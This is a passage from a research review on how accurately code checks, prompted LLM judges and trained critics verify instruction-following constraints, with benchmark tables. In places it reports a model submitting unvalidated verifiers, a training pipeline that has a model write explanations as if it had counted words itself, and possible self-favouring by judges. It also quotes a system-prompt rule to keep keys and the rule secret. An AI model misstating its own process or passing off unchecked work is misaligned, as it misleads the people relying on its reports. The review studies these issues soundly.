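The clearest evidence on generated verifiers comes from agent tasks, in which a model calls tools, changes records or edits software. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 such tasks, then ran the verifiers on hidden solutions already labeled valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. For the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, a fault that testing each verifier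 on one known valid solution would have revealed.

Yin and colleagues then examined 16 faulty verifiers by GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest score in their main comparison. In eight cases, the model had tested its verifier only on solutions that the faulty rule allowed. In the other eight, it submitted the verifier although no valid solution had fully passed. Another model, Qwen3.7 Plus, wrote a verifier that treated a missing optional setting as empty instead of using the documented default. Its tests didn't reveal the error because every valid example included the setting.

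The acceptance rates probably don't apply to constraint checks, since a word count is much easier to verify than a software repair. Some tasks were closer to constraint checking because they only required checking which tools a model had called and with what settings. On those tasks, the verifiers accepted 79% of valid solutions on average. The underlying mistake could occur in any system where one model writes both the code and the tests.

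Generated verifiers can also be too lenient, and so can the official ones that benchmarks use. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official verifiers of several agent benchmarks and found that they were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten checks, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one part removed. People may write lenient checks because they overlook some requirements, while models may write strict ones because they often build a verifier around a single expected solution.

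Even a correct function gives wrong verdicts if it receives the wrong text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), which introduced NSVIF, found that all 23 of NSVIF's false positives occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the response when passing it to the checking code, instead of copying it exactly. Developers can prevent this error by using ordinary code to pass the text.

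Another safeguard is to compare the instruction with the code. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini both the prompt and the source code of its check and asked whether the two matched. It flagged 898 of 900 deliberately broken cases, but the team had refined GPT-5-mini's own prompt on those same cases. They also designed it to flag too much rather than too little, so it would reject some correct checks.

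### What code cannot check

Methods that rely on code tend to leave out whatever code can't check. CRPL's extraction prompt excludes tone, style, humour and creativity. If someone asks for a sincere apology in under 50 words, CRPL would extract only the word limit, so "Sorry." would pass. AutoIF discards instructions that have no working function to check them, and Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that they could easily pair with Python code.

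Code also can't check whether meeting a constraint has ruined the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word more than once. A program can confirm that no word repeats even if the recipe is impossible to follow.

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues' (2026) training method, *MDP-GRPO*, uses only rule-based checks, which they argue eliminate the bias and hallucinations of model judges. This is true of the checks themselves when people write them, but if a model writes them, any misreading of a constraint becomes part of the code and affects every response. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach doesn't naturally extend to subjective, stylistic or underspecified constraints. Those would probably need learned reward models or preference feedback, which could bring back the bias that the rules were meant to avoid.

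## How accurately prompted language models check constraints

Developers usually use an LLM judge to check soft constraints, such as whether an apology sounds sincere, because code can't. Some also use judges for hard constraints to avoid writing a function for each one. A prompted judge needs no extra training, but it makes more mistakes than good code does. It is much worse at spotting violations than at confirming that a response meets a constraint.

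### What the judge receives and returns

The prompt that Lee and colleagues use for MCJudgeBench is typical. It gives the model the instruction, the response and the checklist, along with directions to act as a strict evaluator, judge each constraint independently, assume nothing beyond the text, and give no credit for fluency if the response breaks a constraint. The model returns one label per constraint in JSON. For the response about the fox and the lone tree, the correct labels are "yes", "no" and "yes".

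In other set-ups, the judge writes a short explanation before each verdict, or receives one constraint at a time. In some, the judge gets no checklist and picks which of two responses follows the instruction better.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of a real case in which the judge was wrong. A hidden system prompt tells an assistant never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses but cites the rule. The constraint being checked is that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase the system prompt. The judge passes the response because the assistant kept the key secret, which was good behavior but not what the constraint covered.

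### How many violations judges catch

IF-RewardBench is the most thorough human-labeled test of judge models on ordinary instructions. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. The responses to each instruction all come from one model, which reduces differences in general writing quality. Two annotators labeled each response, and another person reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the remaining cases. Wen and colleagues gave the judge models the instruction, a response and the human-corrected checklist, and asked for all the verdicts at once. A separate group of people did the same task to provide a human baseline.

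| | F1 on met constraints | F1 on violated constraints | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

All of these judges score well in the first column, but a verifier that marked every constraint as met would score about 0.85 there, because the responses meet 74.6% of the constraints. Qwen-3-32B scores about the same as that verifier, and Qwen-2.5-72B scores slightly lower. The comparison is approximate because Wen and colleagues average F1 over instructions. The judges differ far more on violations, where Gemini-3-Pro scores more than twice as high as Qwen-2.5-72B.

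The last column shows how well a judge ranks the responses to an instruction when it scores each one by the share of constraints met. Kendall's tau measures this and is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. If there were no ties, Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609 would mean it ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% for humans.

These pairs are relatively clear-cut. Wen and colleagues counted a pair only if the better response met every constraint that the worse one met, plus at least one more. They also had two annotators review each pair and removed any that either annotator doubted. Real training data includes many pairs in which each response breaks a different constraint, and even people are less sure which of those responses is better.

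### Checklist scores and overall comparisons

Wen and colleagues also tested judges without the checklist. The judge compared every pair of responses, and a chess-style rating system turned the results into a ranking. On average across the benchmark, every general model they tested both ways ranked responses better with the checklist. GPT-5-mini's correlation was 0.519 with the checklist and 0.456 without it, and Qwen-3-32B's was 0.285 with it and 0.129 without it.

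The results differ greatly between types of instruction, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives two correlations, the first using the checklist and the second using overall comparison.

| | Single request | Conversation | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
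| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.244 / 0.189 | 0.259 / 0.163 | 0.352 / 0.035 |

On single requests, the checklist gave GPT-5-mini almost no advantage, and Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without it. Nearly all of the benefit for these three judges came from conversations and system prompts, where the human-corrected checklist already shows which constraints apply. A developer who uses machine-written checklists would probably gain less.

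A second experiment is even less favourable to checklists. Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions with eight responses each, had each judge choose the best response, and measured the share of constraints that the chosen response met. Of the 12 judges they tested with both methods, eight chose better responses by overall comparison than with a checklist, though the differences were small. GPT-5-mini's choices, for example, met 85.7% of constraints with overall comparison and 83.8% with the checklist. One likely reason is that several responses often get the same checklist score, whereas a direct comparison can still separate them. Overall comparison requires more computation, because eight responses need 28 pairwise comparisons but only eight checklist passes.

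Dedicated reward models did much worse at ranking. The best reached a correlation of 0.133, similar to Qwen-3-32B without a checklist. Checklists don't make weak judges accurate, and they help strong judges mainly when the instruction is spread over several messages.

### Which constraints are hardest to judge

Wen and colleagues compared types of constraint using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts agree with the labels and isn't inflated when most labels are "met". Judges did best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and what the benchmark calls "situation", such as writing as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges and humans was also largest on these last two types. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes/no verdict may suit such constraints poorly, since a response can meet them partially.

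Judges also ranked responses less accurately when there were more constraints or when the conversation had at least four turns. Responses from stronger models were harder to rank, probably because they contain subtler mistakes and resemble each other more. A judge may therefore become less reliable as the model it is training improves.

Tests with deliberate violations avoid much of this difficulty. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in long conversations, pairs 500 constraints with tasks and has a model write one answer that satisfies each constraint and one that breaks it. The labels are based on what the model was told to do, and a subset was checked manually. Such tests are a simple way to rule out very poor judges, but deliberate violations are likely to be easier to spot than accidental ones.

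### Partial compliance

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels on MCJudgeBench more often than any other judge, at 85.8%. A verifier that always answers "yes" scores 85.0%, which is only about five fewer correct labels. Eight of the 11 set-ups that Lee and colleagues tested did worse than that verifier, including GPT-5.2 with reasoning, at 80.9%.

The judges are still more useful than such a verifier, as their macro-F1 scores show. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "yes", "partial" and "no", so the rare labels count as much as the common one. Always answering "yes" gives a macro-F1 of about 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 0.637, although it agreed with humans only 82.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning agreed with humans 85.5% of the time, but its macro-F1 was 0.518. A developer who compared these two judges by agreement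 alone would choose the one that is worse at finding faults.

"Partial" was by far the hardest label. On constraints that humans labeled "partial", most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial". In training, this mistake gives full credit to a response that only partly meets the constraint.

This evidence is limited because fewer than 100 of the labels are "partial" or "no", so a few verdicts can shift macro-F1 noticeably. All the responses also come from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues chose it because stronger models make too few mistakes to test a judge, but they note that one of the judges, another small Qwen model, may have favoured responses from its own model family.

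### Repeated and rearranged prompts

A judge can return different verdicts on the same response. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with random sampling. They then turned the randomness off and changed either the prompt or the response in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict. In the prompt, they reordered the sections or the constraints, or changed the formatting of the list. In the response, they replaced a few words or reordered independent sentences, and human annotators confirmed that every label stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of constraints whose verdicts changed.

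| | Any change in five runs | Average between two runs | Rearranged prompt | Rephrased or reordered response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.2 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

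The second column is the fair one to compare with the last two, because all three compare two verdicts at a time. On that basis, rearranging the prompt changed more verdicts than repeating it in six of the nine commercial set-ups. The small open models' verdicts were much less stable when the prompt was repeated. Llama 3.2 3B also often returned output that the program couldn't read, and counting those cases as changes raises its figure for rearranged prompts from 10.5% to 27.6%.

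A judge can be stable without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most stable judge under repetition, but its macro-F1 was only 0.585. Rearranging the prompt or editing the response corrected a wrong verdict about as often as it introduced an error.

This also limits majority voting, which reduces errors that a judge makes in less than half of its runs but increases errors that it makes in more than half. If a judge catches a certain violation in 60% of runs, a majority vote over five independent runs catches it 68% of the time. If the judge catches it in only 30% of runs, the same vote catches it 16% of the time.

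In IF-RewardBench, five votes raised GLM-4.6's rank correlation with the checklist from 0.422 to 0.484, and nine votes did no better. Five votes raised Qwen-3-32B's correlation only from 0.285 to 0.296. Peng and colleagues also found diminishing returns from voting. In IF-RewardBench, reasoning before the verdict helped both judges more than voting did. Without it, GLM-4.6's correlation fell to 0.284 and Qwen-3-32B's to 0.253.

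### One constraint at a time or all at once

In *TinyJudge*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether a judge sees the constraints separately. They took 100 instances with hard constraints and 100 with soft ones from CFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, along with responses from the model they planned to train. Three researchers labeled the results without seeing the automatic verdicts, and a fourth settled serious disagreements. For soft constraints, they used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or 5 as a pass. The table gives each verifier's precision as a percentage.

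| | Hard, all at once | Hard, one at a time | Soft, all at once | Soft, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.7 | 83.8 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 75.8 |

Rule checks reached 96.0% on the hard constraints, ten points above the best judge. This supports the common practice of using code wherever possible, as VerIF does. Judging one constraint at a time helped the three open models, especially Qwen3-32B, but made little difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro.

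Precision normally means the share of passed constraints that the response really met, so 76.5% would mean that nearly a quarter of the passes were wrong. But Zeng and colleagues give no formula, and they also describe the test as measuring agreement with the human labels. The sample is also small. With 100 independent verdicts and a true rate of 80%, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight points, which is as large as most of the gains. Both methods judged the same responses, so the differences between them are more reliable than the individual figures.

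The IF-Critic study seems to contradict this result. As baselines for their specially trained judge, Wen and colleagues tested eight general models on four datasets with 5,335 labeled constraints, 1,275 of which were violated. They gave each model the constraints one at a time and then all together, and averaged its F1 scores for met and violated constraints. Three reasoning models did better with the whole checklist: o4-mini rose from 0.832 to 0.849, DeepSeek-R1 from 0.796 to 0.815, and QwQ-32B from 0.792 to 0.801. Gemini-3-Pro scored about the same either way (0.857 and 0.855). The four models without long reasoning did better with one constraint at a time. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 0.794 to 0.771 with the whole checklist.

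Wen and colleagues' explanation is that judging many constraints together is harder, but that long reasoning lets a model use the checklist to see how the constraints relate. This is plausible for instructions with conditions or several steps, but it doesn't explain why QwQ-32B, which both studies tested, did better checking constraints separately in one study and checking the whole list together in the other.

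The metrics explain much of the difference. Average F1 penalises a judge for wrongly failing good responses, while precision looks only at what the judge passes. The two F1 scores and the label counts are enough to work out both kinds of error. If *F⁺* and *F⁻* are the F1 scores for met and violated constraints, *N* is the number of constraints and *E* = FP + FN is the number of errors, then

$$TP = \frac{F^{+}E}{2(1-F^{+})}, \qquad TN = \frac{F^{-}E}{2(1-F^{-})}, \qquad TP + TN + E = N$$

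Solving this for each dataset and adding up the results gives the approximate figures below, assuming that Wen and colleagues calculated F1 over all the constraints in a dataset together.

| | Violations caught, one at a time | Violations caught, whole checklist | Met constraints wrongly failed, one at a time | Met constraints wrongly failed, whole checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82% | 75% | 8% | 6% |
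| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 68% | 13% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 72% | 73% | 7% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 71% | 61% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 51% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 31% | 26% | 2% | 2% |

Most of the judges, with or without long reasoning, were stricter when given one constraint at a time. QwQ-32B caught 71% of violations, up from 61% with the whole list, but it wrongly failed more than twice as many met constraints. Its passes were correct 91% of the time, up from about 88%, and Zeng and colleagues' table shows a change in the same direction. QwQ-32B therefore behaved similarly in the two studies, and their conclusions differ mainly because they score that behaviour differently. The exception to the pattern was o4-mini, which caught the same share of violations either way and wrongly failed fewer met constraints when given the whole list.

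*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found the same shift in a separate comparison. Judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Judging them together also made Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, pass more responses that met a criterion but also more that didn't. The increase was largest for criteria early or in the middle of the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

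If false positives do more damage during training than false negatives, separate judgements are safer for most of these models, including reasoning models whose average F1 is higher with the full list. However, an instruction with six constraints then needs six calls for every response, and there is little reason to make the extra calls with a model like o4-mini.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

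People also disagree about whether a response meets a constraint, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. In IF-RewardBench, the first two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After discussion and review, a later round of annotators reached 0.87 against the final labels. Zeng and colleagues' annotators reached 0.89 on hard constraints and 0.72 on soft ones. MCJudgeBench reports 0.877 on the tenth of its instances that three people labeled.

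The human baseline in IF-RewardBench scored only 0.744 on violations. Gemini-3-Pro, the best judge, scored 0.06 lower, and Qwen-2.5-72B scored about 0.49 lower. Most of the gap between Gemini-3-Pro and a perfect score therefore also exists for careful human judges.

Human accuracy isn't a strict ceiling, however, because the final labels come from several rounds of checking, and a judge could match them better than new annotators do. Some of the annotators' disagreement with the labels may also come from counting. About a quarter of the benchmark's instructions come from sources with checking code, which Wen and colleagues used for the initial labels. People who count words by eye will sometimes disagree with a correct program. If the program was wrong and the later human review missed the error, a judge with the right answer would be marked wrong.

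The figures may also overstate how much people agree in ordinary use, because researchers such as Wen and colleagues removed unclear cases before measuring agreement. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Developers who train on real requests still need verdicts on such cases.

### Newer judges

Peng and colleagues tested more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in June 2026. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labeled checks on research reports and on records of coding agents at work. Each prompt gives the model one criterion to check. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria marked as met and the share of violated criteria marked as violated, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

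| | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

On research reports, the best judge did as well as humans, and even a 9-billion-parameter model came close to much larger ones. The IF-Critic data implies a balanced accuracy of about 87% for the older Gemini-3-Pro when it checks one constraint at a time. Newer judges are probably better, but the results are only loosely comparable because the tasks differ. Many criteria for research reports concern facts, figures or formatting, which may be easier to check than whether a response imitates Churchill's style.

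Coding agents are harder to judge. Their records average 49,400 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), compared with 7,100 for the reports, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread over many steps. Smaller models lost the most accuracy; Qwen3.5-9B dropped by more than 16 points.

Judges performed worse in another test on coding agents. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) mostly used GPT-5.2 to judge whether agents had followed individual rules. In an earlier audit, the judging method agreed with humans on 69.0% of 919 verdicts (kappa 0.515). When another model replaced the judge, the two models agreed on 62.1% of 116 verdicts (kappa 0.163). Huang and colleagues call this the main uncertainty in their benchmark and rely on broad patterns rather than exact scores.

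Even recent judges can differ in strictness. *ComplexIF* (2026) had three of them score the same saved responses from 14 models. The average score was 68.1% from Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% from GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% from GPT-5.5. This gap of about seven points is much larger than the 1.8-point difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged across the three judges. A model could therefore appear to improve only because its developers changed the judge.

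These scores weren't checked against human labels, so they can't show which judge is right. But they suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 may favour Claude models. It scored three Claude models 7.4 to 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, but scored two Gemini models only 4.3 to 5.6 points higher. Five models are too few to be sure, and Claude's responses might really be better in ways that GPT-5.5 misses.

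Showing the judge less text can make long responses easier to judge. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) ties each constraint, such as "section 2.1 must be in French", to one section of a document and gives the judge only that section. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, reached an F1 of 0.73 against human labels. This works only for constraints on a known part of the response, so it can't help with requirements such as a consistent tone throughout.

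## Verifiers trained or built for constraint checking

Even Gemini-3-Pro, one of the best prompted judges, misses about a fifth of violations, and such large models are slow or expensive to run on every response during training. Several groups have therefore built verifiers for constraint checking. IF-Critic, TinyJudge and a rubric verifier from Meta are fine-tuned models that differ mainly in where their training labels come from. NSVIF is not trained and instead splits the checking among existing models, code and a logic solver.

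### Training on a stronger model's critiques

IF-Critic is a 14-billion-parameter model. It reads an instruction, a response and a checklist, then writes an explanation and a yes/no verdict for every constraint in a single pass. To get training data, Wen and colleagues collected two responses to each of their 55,000 instructions from a pool of 15 models and had DeepSeek-R1 judge them. DeepSeek-R1 makes many mistakes as a judge, so most of the method consists of filtering its output:

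1. DeepSeek-R1 writes five critiques of each response, each covering the whole checklist.
2. Two other models, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B, check whether each explanation is correct and whether the verdict follows from it. If either model objects on either point, the pipeline discards that critique of the constraint. This removed 11.3% of the data.
3. For length constraints, Qwen2.5-72B copies out the part of the response that the limit applies to, and a Python script measures it. DeepSeek-R1 then revises its critique to fit the measurement.
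4. The majority verdict becomes the label. The pipeline drops the constraint if less than 75% of the critiques agree, so if all five are left, at least four must agree.
5. Of the explanations that support the label, the pipeline keeps the one whose wording is most similar to the others.

Step 3 can handle limits on parts of a response, which a simple word-count check can't. One response to the instruction about traditional culture makes three points, and the limit is 12 words per point. After a model copies out the points, a script can count their words, which come to 14, 14 and 15, all over the limit. The prompt tells DeepSeek-R1 to write its explanation as if it had done the counting itself. IF-Critic learns from these explanations but has no script when it judges new responses, so it has to count the words itself.

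In a manual check of 353 constraints, 96.0% of the final verdicts and 92.4% of the explanations were completely correct, so about 4% of the training labels are still wrong.

Wen and colleagues used 60% of the data to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a critic and the rest to train that critic further with DPO. The fine-tuned critic writes ten critiques of a response, and one with at least one wrong verdict becomes the rejected example. The chosen example is a copy of that critique with only the wrong parts replaced, using explanations from the critic's other attempts that reached the right verdict. For instance, if the critic wrongly passes the fox response on the letter "e", the two critiques have identical text about sentence count and grammar and differ only in the part about "e".

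### How accurate IF-Critic is

The test uses the same four datasets as the previous section's comparison of prompted judges. Each score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for met constraints and one for violated constraints.

| | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Critic | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.895 | 0.866 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, one at a time | 0.816 | 0.864 | 0.818 | 0.930 | 0.857 |
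| Gemini-3-Pro, whole checklist | 0.822 | 0.877 | 0.794 | 0.926 | 0.855 |
| o4-mini, whole checklist | 0.832 | 0.848 | 0.782 | 0.932 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1, whole checklist | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.745 | 0.883 | 0.815 |

IF-Critic beats DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote its training critiques, on all four datasets. It loses to Gemini-3-Pro on CFBench, and to both Gemini-3-Pro and o4-mini on Multi-IF. The Multi-IF losses matter less because code can check all of that dataset's constraints, and a developer would normally use code for them.

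IF-Critic's overall lead depends on EvalCritic. EvalCritic's instructions come from the data that Wen and colleagues later used to train other models, and its checklists come from the same generator that produced IF-Critic's training checklists. The other three datasets came with their own checklists, and on those Gemini-3-Pro averages 0.871 when it judges one constraint at a time, while IF-Critic averages 0.865. IF-Critic is probably about as accurate as Gemini-3-Pro, which is still impressive for a model of its size.

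The two F1 scores also give a rough estimate of how often each type of error occurs. By the same calculation as in the previous section, IF-Critic catches about 78% of violations and wrongly fails about 5% of met constraints, compared with 82% and 8% for Gemini-3-Pro when it judges constraints separately. A developer who worries most about false positives (violations judged as met) might still prefer Gemini-3-Pro, despite its lower average.

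Wen and colleagues also tested IF-Critic against four models built to compare responses, using pairs in which only one response met every constraint. IF-Critic chose the correct response in 88% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset, while none of the others exceeded 77%. However, the researchers removed every pair that IF-Critic scored as a tie, so these figures exclude the cases in which it couldn't tell a fully compliant response from a faulty one.

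### Which steps matter most

Wen and colleagues retrained the critic with parts of the method removed or changed. The table averages their results over the four datasets. The full method scores 0.865 here instead of 0.866 because the reported figures differ slightly.

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.865 |
| No cross-checking by other models | 0.854 |
| No selection of explanations | 0.838 |
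| No majority vote on verdicts | 0.829 |
| No counting by code | 0.816 |
| No filtering at all | 0.790 |
| Fine-tuning without DPO | 0.819 |
| Fine-tuning with ordinary DPO pairs | 0.805 |

Counting is the most valuable filter. Without it, the score on Multi-IF falls from 0.895 to 0.825. Better length labels in training evidently help the critic judge length, even though it can't run code later. Cross-checking adds only about one point, which might be noise if each version was trained once.

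DPO on ordinary pairs, which contrast a whole critique that has more correct verdicts with one that has fewer, left the critic worse than fine-tuning alone. DPO on pairs that differed only where a verdict was wrong improved it by almost five points. The critiques in an ordinary pair also differ in many wording choices unrelated to the error, and DPO learns from those differences too.

IF-Critic also needs a reasonably large base model. Versions built on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged between 0.80 and 0.84, but a 32-billion-parameter version did no better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

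### Small classifiers for single types of constraint

TinyJudge gets by with much smaller models because it asks less of each one. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 0.6 billion parameters each. They return a yes/no verdict without an explanation, and each handles one type of soft constraint:

- style, such as answering as a weary film noir detective
- meaning, such as explaining code refactoring through a metaphor about pruning a bonsai
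- structure, such as a final paragraph that responds to an idea in the first

Code checks the hard constraints. To choose the three types of soft constraint, Zeng and colleagues sorted those in the training data from *VerIF* into seven categories and trained a separate model on each. The models trained on style, structure or meaning met every constraint in 49% to 50% of CFBench instructions, compared with 45% to 47% for the models trained on the other four categories, which Zeng and colleagues then left out. This may be a sensible choice of training material, but TinyJudge therefore has no classifier for constraints such as switching between languages or avoiding certain grammatical forms.

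Gemini-3.0-Pro adds a soft constraint to a request, several smaller models answer it, and Gemini-3.0-Pro labels each answer as compliant or not. The classifiers learn to predict these labels.

The next table gives the precision of different set-ups by model size.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.913 | | |
| One model for the same three types | | 0.820 | 0.865 | | |
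| One model for all types | | 0.699 | 0.751 | | |
| Prompted Qwen3 | | | | 0.742 | 0.795 |

Splitting the work between specialist models helps at both sizes where the comparison is possible. Zeng and colleagues highlight a 12-point gain over Qwen3-32B, which the 4B specialists achieved. The 0.6B version, after which TinyJudge is named, beats Qwen3-32B by about six points.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the reference labels are averages of five evaluations by Gemini-3.0-Pro, whose verdicts the classifiers were also trained on. The test therefore measures how closely the classifiers match Gemini, and a classifier that copied all of Gemini's mistakes would get a perfect score. Qwen3-32B is at a disadvantage because it wasn't trained on those verdicts. Zeng and colleagues tested prompted judges against human labels, but they don't report a similar test for the classifiers,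 or how many good responses the classifiers reject.

The speed advantage is much clearer. The 0.6B classifiers took 69 milliseconds per response, compared with 360 for Qwen3-32B and 32 for rules alone. A training run took 8.1 hours with TinyJudge and 23.4 with Qwen3-32B. The 4B specialists were slightly faster than the 0.6B ones, at 59 milliseconds, so model size can't explain all of the measured time.

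### Training on human verdicts

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at Meta, trained their verifier on human verdicts rather than a model's. Annotators from Surge, a data-labeling company, went through each checklist (which the paper calls a "rubric"), decided whether the response met each item, and wrote a short justification.

In one of their examples, the user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, with each trail name in a header that is bold, italic and underlined. The response has eight hikes, but its headers are only bold. The annotator answers no to the question about headers and yes to the other six.

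Training has two stages. In the first, Llama 4 Maverick, a large open-weight model from Meta, learns to imitate the annotators' justifications and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. In the second, on about 14,000 prompts, the model writes its own justifications, and reinforcement learning rewards it for the share of its verdicts that match the annotators'. The reward depends only on the verdicts, so the verifier's reasoning can differ from the annotators'.

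The reward has the same weakness as plain accuracy. A verifier that answered yes to every question about the hikes would still get a reward of 6/7. Catching the faulty headers raises the reward to 1, which encourages the verifier to look for violations, but each violation it catches counts no more than an easy yes.

He and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on held-out data:

| | Average F1 |
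|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 0.515 |
| After imitating annotators | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

Both stages improved the verifier substantially, but it only matches o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that needed none of these labels. If the training rubrics are about as long as those in the AdvancedIF benchmark, which average 6 to 10 items, the annotators gave well over 100,000 verdicts. The effort may still have been worthwhile, because developers can run their own verifier as often as they like. Zeng and colleagues considered models available only through a company's API impractical for reinforcement learning because of request limits.

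It's hard to tell how close 0.728 is to human performance, because IF-RewardBench gives separate human scores for met and violated constraints, and He and colleagues don't split their average that way.

During training, the verifier also depends on rubrics written by another fine-tuned copy of Llama 4 Maverick. When a language model matched these rubrics against ones written by experts, the F1 was 0.790, up from 0.639 before fine-tuning. Because the two sets don't fully match, even a perfect verifier would sometimes check the wrong criteria.

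### Combining code and judges with logic

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* presents NSVIF, which treats an instruction as a logical formula that combines its constraints. Each constraint is a predicate, a statement about the response that is either true or false.

For the earlier request to make a text rhyme if it is a poem and to use bullet points otherwise, a language model first lists the predicates and writes a formula like the one given earlier. The model then decides how to check each predicate. For bullet points, it would write a Python function, with up to three attempts to repair code that crashes. If the code still fails, a model judges that predicate instead. For rhyme, it would write a short prompt asking a model for the verdict. Finally, Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the verdicts. The response passes if the formula holds; otherwise,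 the output names the violated constraint.

The paper tests NSVIF on VIFBench, a set of 820 instruction-response pairs. In 391 of them the response complies fully, and in 429 it doesn't. The F1 scores below are for recognizing fully compliant responses.

| Underlying model | NSVIF | The same model prompted as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.2% | 71.2% |
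| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.9% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3% | 66.6% |

The judges in the last column are weak baselines. Passing every response would give an F1 of 64.6%, and GPT-4.1 did little better because it wrongly passed 347 of the 429 faulty responses. More elaborate prompting raised its F1 to 78.9%. A version of NSVIF that kept the formula but used a model for every predicate reached 84.0%, so checking some predicates with code adds almost 11 points.

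VIFBench also suits this design unusually well. It has only about ten types of constraint, all for English writing tasks, and the only soft ones are topic and tone. Its designers produced each faulty response by leaving one code-checkable constraint out of the prompt, then used programs to confirm the violation, so a verifier that writes similar programs will do well. The instructions shown in the paper also just list constraints that all apply, so they barely test the ability to handle conditions, which is the main reason to use a formula.

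Besides the 23 false positives caused by altered text, NSVIF with GPT-4.1 wrongly failed 18 compliant responses. Twelve of these errors came from wrong verdicts on soft constraints, and four came from code that failed and left the decision to a model. In one case the model invented a constraint, and in another it altered the text.

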